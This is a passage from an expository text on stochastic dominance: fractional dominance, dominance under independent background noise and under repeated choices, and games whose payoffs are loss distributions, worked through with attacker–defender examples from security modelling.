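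These orders have a parameter γ between 0 and 1. For losses, each order uses the preferences of everyone for whom an extra unit of a large loss is at least γ times as bad as an extra unit of any smaller loss. At γ = 0 this group includes everyone with an increasing disutility function, and at γ = 1 it includes only those whose increasing disutility function is convex. X is better than Y if, above every loss level t, the area between the two exceedance curves where X's curve is higher is at most γ times the area where it is lower.

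Suppose the choice is between a certain loss of 1.8 and an even chance of losing 1 or 3. The certain loss has the higher exceedance probability between 1 and 1.8, where the area between the two curves is 0.4, and the lower one between 1.8 and 3, where the area is 0.6. The ratio of these areas is 2/3, so the certain loss is better for every γ from 2/3 up. A certain loss of 1.5 is better for every γ from 1/3 up, and a certain loss of 2 is better only for γ = 1.

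None of these orders ranks A against B. Each ranks a pair only when all risk averters and some other people agree on which action is better, so it can rank only pairs that second-order dominance already ranks. Almost dominance ranks A against B because it does not require every risk averter to agree.

Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) emphasise that the gap between the first and second orders can be filled in more than one way. According to *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (2023), Peter Fishburn made the first attempt in 1980, by integrating distribution functions a fractional number of times. The 2023 paper itself converts outcomes to another scale and applies second-order dominance there. Rachel Huang and colleagues (2020) limit how fast the slope of the disutility function may fall per unit of loss. A limit of a factor of 2.7 per unit, for example, still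 allows a fall by a factor of about 20 over three units, whereas γ limits the total fall over the whole range. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) bounds relative risk aversion instead, so its limit applies to proportional changes. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) replaces the fixed γ with more flexible conditions and ranks some pairs that no suitable fixed γ can. These rules can differ in which pairs they leave unranked, so a company that adopts one has to decide which kind of risk-seeking it considers reasonable.

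### Adding an unrelated risk

The comparisons so far have included only the loss from each action. Suppose the company also faces a loss Z that is independent of its choice, and compares its total losses A + Z and B + Z.

The total is greater than a level s in the following cases. If Z is between s − 2 and s − 1, the action's own loss must be greater than 1, which is 0.30 less likely under A. If Z is between s − 3 and s − 2, the action's loss must be 3, which is 0.05 more likely under A. For any other Z, the choice makes no difference. A therefore lowers the chance of a total above s by

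0.30 × P(s − 2 < Z ≤ s − 1) − 0.05 × P(s − 3 < Z ≤ s − 2).

This is nonnegative for every s exactly when Z is never more than six times as likely to fall in one interval of length 1 as in the next interval up. An exponential loss meets this condition if its mean is at least 1/log 6, or about 0.56. So a background risk smaller than the losses at stake is enough to make A + Z dominate B + Z. For repair and replacement, the factor can be as high as 8,999, so a mean of 0.11 is enough.

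Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if X and Y have finite means and X has the lower one, there is an independent Z for which X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Conversely, if X + Z dominates Y + Z and the two sums have different distributions, X must have the lower mean. For any finite list of actions with different means and all moments finite, a single Z works for every pair. If the company has that Z as its background risk, dominance ranks the whole list by the mean.

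This works because adding Z replaces the gap between the exceedance curves of Y and X at each level with an average of the gaps around it, weighted by the density of Z. The total area of the gap, counting violations as negative, is the difference between the means, which is positive. If the density of Z hardly changes over the range of the two losses, the weighted average is positive too. This is hard to achieve at every level, including far out in the tails. Pomatto and colleagues start with normal noise and, with a small probability, add further independent terms that make the tails heavier.

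They also ask how large the noise must be. To make a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability dominate not gambling, they construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525. If the noise is instead *two-sided exponential*, with a density that falls exponentially on both sides of its peak, a standard deviation of about $85 is enough.

If two losses have equal means, adding noise cannot make either one first-order dominate the other. But Pomatto and colleagues prove that if one has a lower variance, suitable noise makes it second-order dominate the other. This ranks the earlier pair with means of 2 and variances of 4 and 9, which second-order dominance alone leaves unranked.

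### Why the noise needs heavy tails

Bounded noise cannot make A dominate B. If Z has a largest possible value, the total can come close to that value plus 3 only if the action's own loss is 3, which is more likely under A. Normal noise cannot do it either, because the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring intervals grows without limit in its upper tail. With a standard deviation of 10, the ratio reaches 6 about 18 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of such a value is below 1 in 10⁷⁰, but dominance requires that A's total be no more likely than B's to exceed any given level, however unlikely that level is.

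The requirement follows from exponential disutility. Someone with disutility exp(sx) prefers B to A if s is above 1.79. Adding independent noise Z multiplies both expected disutilities by E[exp(sZ)], so this person still prefers B if that factor is finite. A + Z can therefore dominate B + Z only if the factor is infinite for every s above 1.79. Both actions then have infinite expected disutility for these people, so expected disutility no longer ranks B above A, but it doesn't rank A above B either.

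This makes the theorem less useful as advice to a company whose total loss is capped, because its background risk is then bounded and, strictly speaking, A never dominates. The company can still argue that violations of the dominance condition are very improbable, but that only justifies tolerating them, as under almost dominance.

### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, independently discovered the effect of background risk and built on it a theory of rational choice in which an option is permissible exactly when no available option first-order dominates it. Without background risk, the theory permits almost anything. For example, it permits choosing a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney argues that background risk removes most of this freedom for people who care about the total amount of value in the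 world, because they are very uncertain how much value there is apart from their own choice.

His main theorem shows that one option dominates another under background risk if the area favouring it, divided by the area against it, is greater than the largest ratio between the noise's density at any two points no farther apart than the range of outcomes. For A and B, the first ratio is 6 and the range is 2. Two-sided exponential noise meets this condition if its scale, the distance over which the density falls by a factor of 2.7, is above 1.12, although a scale of 0.56 is enough for dominance in this pair.

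The limit of 6 is the same as in almost dominance, and for the same reason. The chance that X + Z exceeds s is the expected value of an increasing function of X whose slope at x is the density of Z at s − x. Noise with a slowly changing density therefore smooths the sudden jumps in disutility that block ordinary dominance. Leshno and Levy assume that there are no such jumps, while Tarsney derives this from facts about the agent's situation.

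In one of his examples, the background risk is two-sided exponential and stays within 500 lives of its centre with 95% probability. An option causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. It is better than doing nothing on average if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If it instead saves 2,000 lives with probability p, it is better on average if p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if p is above about 0.0030.

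Tarsney considers this difference an advantage. Comparing expectations can require someone to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Under his theory, a given background risk sets a probability below which such a chance cannot dominate, however large the prize. If the sure option saves 10 lives and the middle half of the background distribution is a billion lives wide, that probability is around 1 in 100 million. The same thing happens with losses. For a 0.1% chance of losing 1,999 to dominate a certain loss of 2, two-sided exponential noise would need a scale of about 2 million.

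The theory needs background risk with tails at least as heavy as exponential. Tarsney gives three arguments for them:

- With lighter tails, a person would have to be ever more confident, without limit, that one extreme amount of value is likelier than a neighbouring one, although no evidence supports such fine distinctions.
- A standard way of assigning probabilities to the size of the universe gives much heavier tails than exponential, and more space probably means more beings whose welfare counts.
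- Anyone who gives even a small probability to a heavy-tailed model has heavy tails overall, because that model determines the far tails of the mixture.

The last argument is not enough for the theory, because the background risk must be widely spread as well as heavy-tailed. Suppose the background risk Z is normal with standard deviation 0.5 in 99% of cases and two-sided exponential with scale 10 in the rest. Its tails are heavy enough, but Z is about 21 times as likely to be between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, so A + Z does not dominate B + Z. Tarsney recognises that a wide spread is needed and argues that uncertainty about the value in the whole universe easily provides it, but a company that cares only about its own accounts cannot use that argument.

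Another objection is that the ranking now depends on matters unrelated to the choice, as it does with expected shortfall. While Z is unknown, the theory requires A. If the company learned Z before deciding, neither action would dominate, whatever the value of Z, and the theory would permit B. The company could therefore escape the requirement by looking up a number that has no bearing on the difference between the actions.

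Tarsney's case for dominance explains why choosing A is reasonable while Z is unknown. Whatever total someone hopes to stay below, A + Z is at least as likely to stay below it as B + Z, so a person who cares only about the total cannot point to any advantage of B. It does not explain why choosing B should become permissible again once Z is known, whatever its value. Someone who minimises the mean avoids the puzzle by choosing A in every case, but that requires assuming more than dominance.

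Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave the merits of two options undefined whenever neither dominates. Even with background risk, the theory does not rank any pair with equal means, or any pair for which the background noise is too small or its tails are too light. This gap is serious if a theory of choice must determine which risks are worth taking. It matters less if dominance is used only to rule out bad options and agents choose among the rest according to their own attitudes to risk.

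### Repeating the choice

A company that faces the same choice every week can compare the total loss from each option over n weeks. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent losses distributed like X, and Y₁, …, Yₙ independent losses distributed like Y. X *dominates Y in large numbers* if X₁ + … + Xₙ first-order dominates Y₁ + … + Yₙ for every sufficiently large n.

Aubrun and Nechita (2007), in *Stochastic domination for iterated convolutions and catalytic majorization*, found a condition for this in terms of the *moment generating function*, the expected value of exp(λX) as a function of λ. For bounded losses, X dominates in large numbers if all of the following are true:

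- E[exp(λX)] is lower than E[exp(λY)] for every positive λ.
- E[exp(λX)] is higher than E[exp(λY)] for every negative λ.
- X has the lower mean, the lower largest value and the lower smallest value.

If we allow equality in each comparison, the conditions are also necessary for the total of X to dominate at even a single n. The first is necessary because exp(λx) is increasing and its expected value for a total of n independent losses is the n-th power of its expected value for one loss.

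The sufficiency proof uses *Cramér's theorem* on rare averages. For a level t above the mean of X, the chance that the average of n independent draws of X exceeds t shrinks roughly like exp(−n r(t)), where r(t) is the largest value of λt − log E[exp(λX)] over all positive λ. A lower moment generating function gives a higher r(t), so high averages become rare faster for X than for Y. The same argument with negative λ covers low averages, and for t between the two means, the comparison follows from the law of large numbers.

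A and B fail the first condition. The difference between their moment generating functions, A's minus B's, is

0.30 exp(λ) − 0.35 exp(2λ) + 0.05 exp(3λ) = 0.05 exp(λ) (exp(λ) − 1)(exp(λ) − 6).

For positive λ, this changes from negative to positive at λ = log 6 ≈ 1.79, the same value as for the entropic measure, so no number of repetitions makes A dominate. A also cannot dominate because the worst possible total, 3n, is more likely under A (probability 0.15ⁿ) than under B (0.10ⁿ). B cannot dominate either, because it has the higher mean.

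Repetition still strengthens the case for A:

| Repetitions | Chance of the worst total, A | Chance of the worst total, B | Violation ratio | Largest M/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | 0.024 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 0.0048 | 208 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 560 |

After four repetitions, someone can prefer B only if they consider some further unit of total loss more than 560 times as bad as another. A company that can absorb single losses of 3 may therefore reject B with a very small tolerance, although dominance never requires it to reject B.

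For other pairs, repetition does produce dominance, but the dominance can disappear and return as repetitions are added. In an example by Aubrun and Nechita, one action loses 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and the other loses 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 1. Neither dominates in a single choice. The total of the first dominates for every even number of repetitions, but for odd numbers only from nine on. So dominance ranks the two actions for a company that makes the choice twice but not for one that makes it three times. Aubrun and Nechita also show that the number of repetitions needed can be arbitrarily large, so knowing that dominance will eventually appear may not help a company that makes the choice ten times.

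The conditions are equivalent to having a lower entropic measure at every parameter, including negative ones. The same condition determines when a bounded extra loss is enough to create dominance, and Mu and colleagues note that either result can be used to derive their weighted averages of entropic measures. Heavy-tailed noise therefore ranks A above B where repetition cannot.

Normal losses with different standard deviations also stay unranked, however often they are repeated. For example, if the means are 5 and 6 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distribution functions of the totals over 100 repetitions cross at 400, ten standard deviations below the mean of each total. For losses from a finite list, dominance in large numbers also implies that the tail order agrees, since the tail order corresponds to very large λ, so repetition never ranks a pair on which the tail order and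 the mean disagree.

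## What happens in games whose payoffs are distributions?

So far, the company's loss has depended only on its own action and on chance. In security, it also depends on an opponent who chooses the attack. Rass devised the tail order for that case. Game theory models such a conflict as a *game*, in which each player has a list of actions and the players' chosen actions together determine the outcome.

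Most game theory describes each outcome with a number. In *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, Rass, König and Schauer argue that one number is not enough for attacks that combine several methods, such as malware and the deception of employees, and stay hidden for as long as possible. The defender rarely knows what the attacker wants or how far the attack has got, and experts disagree about the damage. The researchers therefore assign each combination of attack and defence a loss distribution, which they can build directly from the experts' ratings.

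*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) gives another reason to keep the distribution. In one of its examples, the loss is 2, 3, 4 or 6, depending on what the two players do. The expected loss in equilibrium is 3.6, but the actual loss is higher 56% of the time, so insurance that covers only 3.6 would often fall short. Minimising this percentage alone would not help, because raising the expected loss can also lower it.

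### From numbers to distributions

In a two-player *distribution-valued game*, player 1 (here the attacker) chooses a row of a table, player 2 (the defender) chooses a column, and the cell where the row and column meet contains a loss distribution. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses an action at random, with fixed probabilities. The probabilities can also represent shares of a limited resource, such as the fraction of a guard's time spent at each of several sites. If the attacker chooses row i with probability xᵢ and the defender independently chooses column j with probability yⱼ, the loss follows a mixture in which the distribution in cell (i, j) has weight xᵢyⱼ.

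The defender wants this mixture to rank low in the tail order, and the attacker wants it to rank high. With numerical payoffs, such a game is called *zero-sum*, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Distributions cannot add up to zero, so Bürgin uses the term for games in which the two players rank the same distributions in opposite order.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game with numerical payoffs has one if the players may mix. Rass hoped that a total order would make distributions enough like numbers for Nash's theorem to apply. He relied on Glicksberg's extension of the theorem, but Bürgin points out that the extension also assumes numerical payoffs.

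### A game without an equilibrium

Bürgin and colleagues disproved the claim with a game in which every loss is 1, 2 or 3, so that the tail order ranks all the distributions involved. Each cell gives the probabilities of these three losses, in that order:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

The tail order first compares the chance of a loss of 3. This chance is 0.5 if the row and the column have the same number, and 0.1 otherwise. The attacker therefore wants the numbers to match, and the defender wants them to differ.

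If the attacker chooses row 1 with a probability above 1/2, the defender's only best reply is column 2, and the attacker's only best reply to that is row 2, so this cannot be an equilibrium. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way, and so does any uneven mix by the defender. The only remaining candidate is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/2.

If the defender does so, the chance of a loss of 3 is 0.30 whatever the attacker does. The chance of a loss of 2 then decides which strategy is best for the attacker:

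| Attacker's strategy | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Always row 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Always row 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Bürgin and colleagues print 0.35 instead of 0.45 for row 1, but the three probabilities would then add up to 0.9. The attacker does better with row 1 than with the even mix, so the last candidate is not an equilibrium either, and the game has none. The defender would also rather switch to column 1, which lowers the chance of a loss of 2 from 0.20 to 0.15.

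### Why a total order causes the failure

A player mixes in equilibrium only if all the actions in the mix are equally good against the opponent's strategy. With numerical payoffs, the opponent can choose probabilities that make two actions tie. But under a total order, two distributions tie only if they are identical. If the order also satisfies independence, the better of two different distributions is better than any mixture of them. All the actions that a player mixes in equilibrium must therefore lead to the same loss distribution. The defender can choose a probability that gives both rows the same chance of a loss of 3, but it would give them the same chance of a loss of 2 only by coincidence.

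The mean-first order fails in this game for the same reason. Each player's actions have equal means if the attacker chooses row 1 with probability 0.5625 and the defender chooses column 1 with probability 0.4375. But the second moment is then 3.97 for row 1 and 4.07 for row 2, so the attacker would always choose row 2.

Bürgin traces the problem to the order's lack of continuity. A standard proof of Nash's theorem uses *Kakutani's fixed-point theorem*, which requires that when a sequence of strategies converges, any limit of best replies to them is a best reply to the limiting strategy. Here, row 2 is the attacker's best reply whenever the defender chooses column 1 with a probability slightly below 1/2. Row 2 would therefore have to be a best reply at 1/2 too, but the only best reply there is row 1.

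Games like this are common. Bürgin proved that if we draw all the entries at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an equilibrium in which any player mixes is zero. An equilibrium then exists only if the game about the worst category alone has an equilibrium without mixing. For zero-sum games, the probability of this is about 67% with two actions per player, 30% with three and about 4% with five.

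### Equilibria for a fixed power

If we replace each distribution with its k-th moment, we get an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. To find the attacker's part, let x be the probability of row 1. In row 1, the k-th moment is higher in column 1 than in column 2 by

0.4 × 3ᵏ − 0.1 × 2ᵏ − 0.3,

and in row 2 it is higher in column 2 than in column 1 by

0.4 × 3ᵏ + 0.1 × 2ᵏ − 0.5.

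The defender is indifferent between the columns when x times the first difference equals 1 − x times the second. This gives

x = 0.5 + 0.125 × (2ᵏ − 1)/(3ᵏ − 1),

which is close to 0.5 + 0.125 × (2/3)ᵏ for large k. By a similar calculation, the defender chooses column 1 with probability 1 − x.

| k | Attacker's probability of row 1 | Defender's probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
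| 2 | 0.5469 | 0.4531 |
| 5 | 0.5160 | 0.4840 |
| 10 | 0.5022 | 0.4978 |
| 20 | 0.50004 | 0.49996 |

The attacker's probabilities for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on form a hyperreal number that is greater than 1/2 by an infinitely small amount. If the players could use such probabilities, they would be in equilibrium, because neither could improve the k-th moment for any k. Every finite game with hyperreal payoffs has an equilibrium of this kind. This follows from Nash's theorem by the *transfer principle*, under which every true statement about the real numbers that can be written in a certain formal language is also true of the hyperreal numbers. Nash's theorem can be written in that language.

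No random number generator can produce an infinitely small bias, and the nearest ordinary probability is 1/2, which is not an equilibrium. For someone with disutility xᵏ and a large k, the difference hardly matters. At k = 20, the attacker can raise the expected disutility by less than 0.01% by abandoning the even mix, but under the tail order no such gain is negligible.

### Why learning can settle on the wrong point

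Early versions of HyRiM looked for equilibria using *fictitious play*. The two players repeat the game, and each always chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies lead to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game with numerical payoffs.

In the counterexample, each player's reply depends only on the probability of a loss of 3, unless the opponent's past frequencies are exactly even. The second category only breaks these ties, so the players' frequencies still approach 1/2, the equilibrium when only losses of 3 are considered.

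*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* describes a more drastic failure. The losses in this game are close to the following values, and each varies by at most 1 in either direction:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack 2 | 5 | 1 |

If only the means matter, the defender should choose defence 1 with probability 0.4, and the expected loss is 2.6. Under the tail order, a single past use of attack 2 rules out defence 1 forever, because that defence might lead to a loss near 5. Likewise, a single past use of defence 1 makes the attacker choose attack 2 forever.

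Suppose play starts with attack 1 and defence 1. The attacker switches to attack 2, and one round later the defender switches to defence 2. Neither switches again, and the loss is about 1 in every round. The attacker could now cause a loss of about 3 with attack 1, but stays with attack 2 in the hope of meeting defence 1, which the defender gave up long ago.

*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* explains why Robinson's theorem does not prevent this. For any desired accuracy, her proof gives a sufficient number of rounds, which is proportional to the largest payoff. When the payoffs are sequences of moments that grow without limit, the largest payoff is an infinite hyperreal number, so no finite number of rounds is enough.

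### The lexicographic Nash equilibrium

*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* proposes a different solution, the *lexicographic Nash equilibrium*. Each loss category is treated as a separate game, and the games are ranked by importance, with the worst category first. A pair of strategies is a lexicographic Nash equilibrium if, whenever a player deviates to improve their result in one category, the opponent can then worsen that player's result in a more important one.

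The even mix in the counterexample meets this condition. The attacker raises the chance of a loss of 2 from 0.20 to 0.25 by moving to row 1. The defender can reply with column 2, which cuts the chance of a loss of 3 from 0.30 to 0.10.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, had already used the same name for something else. Their payoffs are ordinary numbers, but each player has a ranked list of theories about what the others will do. Their equilibria use exactly the same strategies as ordinary Nash equilibria, so they exist whenever Nash equilibria do. They also mention work from the 1970s by Fishburn and Skala on whether equilibria exist in zero-sum games with non-Archimedean utilities, a class that includes lexicographic ones.

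To compute the defender's strategy, Rass and colleagues solve a series of *linear programs*, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints:

1. Choose the defender's probabilities so that the highest chance of the worst loss, over all the attacker's actions, is as low as possible. Call this chance v₁.
2. Require the chance of the worst loss to stay at or below v₁ for every action of the attacker. Subject to this, minimise the highest chance of the second-worst loss.
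3. Continue with the next category, adding a constraint each time, until only one strategy is left or there are no more categories.

For the counterexample, let y be the defender's probability of column 1. The first program minimises v subject to

0.5y + 0.1(1 − y) ≤ v and 0.1y + 0.5(1 − y) ≤ v.

The solution is y = 1/2 and v₁ = 0.3. No other y keeps both chances at or below 0.3, so the second program also has the solution y = 1/2, where the chance of a loss of 2 is at most 0.25.

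### Would a deviation provoke a reply?

Rass and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a Nash equilibrium. They argue that if the game is repeated, the attacker still has no real reason to deviate, because the defender would respond and leave the attacker worse off.

But once the defender has moved to column 2, the attacker can move to row 2 and cause a loss of 3 with probability 0.5. The defender then moves to column 1, the attacker returns to row 1, and the cycle repeats. The definition covers only the first reply, with no reason why the players should stop there. The argument also holds only if the defender notices the deviation, which is doubtful when the attacker's main skill is staying hidden.

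A better argument for the even mix doesn't depend on replies. The even mix is the defender's only strategy that limits the chance of a loss of 3 to 0.30 whatever the attacker does. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* compares lexicographic equilibria with such *security strategies*, which protect a player against the worst an opponent can do.

The even mix still leaves a gap between what the two players can guarantee. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can guarantee. Here, both guarantees have a 0.30 chance of a loss of 3, but the chance of a loss of 2 is 0.25 in the defender's and 0.15 in the attacker's. This gap rules out an equilibrium, though a defender who mainly wants protection can accept it.

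The linear programs do not always find the safest strategy, though. Suppose the game is as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |

In both columns, row 1 has the higher chance of a loss of 3, so the attacker always prefers it. The defender's best reply is column 2, so this game has a Nash equilibrium without mixing. But the second program also guards against the 0.5 chance of a loss of 2 in row 2, a row the attacker has no reason to choose, so its solution is to play column 1 with probability 0.8. Against row 1, this gives a 0.18 chance of a loss of 2, compared with 0.10 for always playing column 2.

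*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* also defines the lexicographic equilibrium through best replies. Each player first finds the best replies for the worst category, then chooses among them by the next category, and so on. Read literally, this gives the best reply in the tail order, so the equilibrium would again have to be a Nash equilibrium, which the counterexample doesn't have. In the accompanying proof, the players are instead restricted to the equilibria for the worst category when they turn to the next. In the last example, this limits the attacker to row 1 and correctly leads the defender to column 2.

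### Incomparable mixtures and Pareto optimality

The tail order could rank every mixture in all these games, but for densities outside the classes that it ranks completely, a player may have no best reply. In the smooth counterexample, the tail order could not rank an even mixture of "low" and "high" against g. If the attacker tosses a fair coin between two rows, one with "low" and the other with "high" in column 1, and both with g in column 2, then column 1 gives the defender the even mixture and column 2 gives g, so the defender has no best reply.

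Bürgin and colleagues suggest using Pareto optimality or other established concepts instead. In a *Pareto–Nash equilibrium*, neither player can improve one of their several objectives without worsening another while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Bürgin divides the range of losses into segments and uses each segment's contribution to the expected loss as an objective. If each player combines their objectives into a weighted sum with positive weights, the result is an ordinary game. It has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a Pareto–Nash equilibrium of the original game.

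For the counterexample, we can use the chances of a loss greater than 1 and greater than 2 as the two objectives. In a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, neither player can then switch to a loss distribution that is better for them by first-order dominance. With any positive weights on the objectives, the attacker plays row 1 with a probability strictly between 0.5 and 0.625. The even mix is the limit as the second objective gets nearly all the weight, but it is not itself a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, because the attacker can move to row 1 and raise the chance of a loss greater than 1 from 0.50 to 0.55 without lowering the chance of a loss greater than 2.

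Rass and colleagues object that practitioners find weights hard to choose and often have a clear order of priorities. In a factory with robots, for example, preventing injuries comes before saving money. In Bürgin's experiments with random games, different weights often gave completely different equilibria. In the counterexample, however, changing the weights changes each player's probabilities by less than 0.125.
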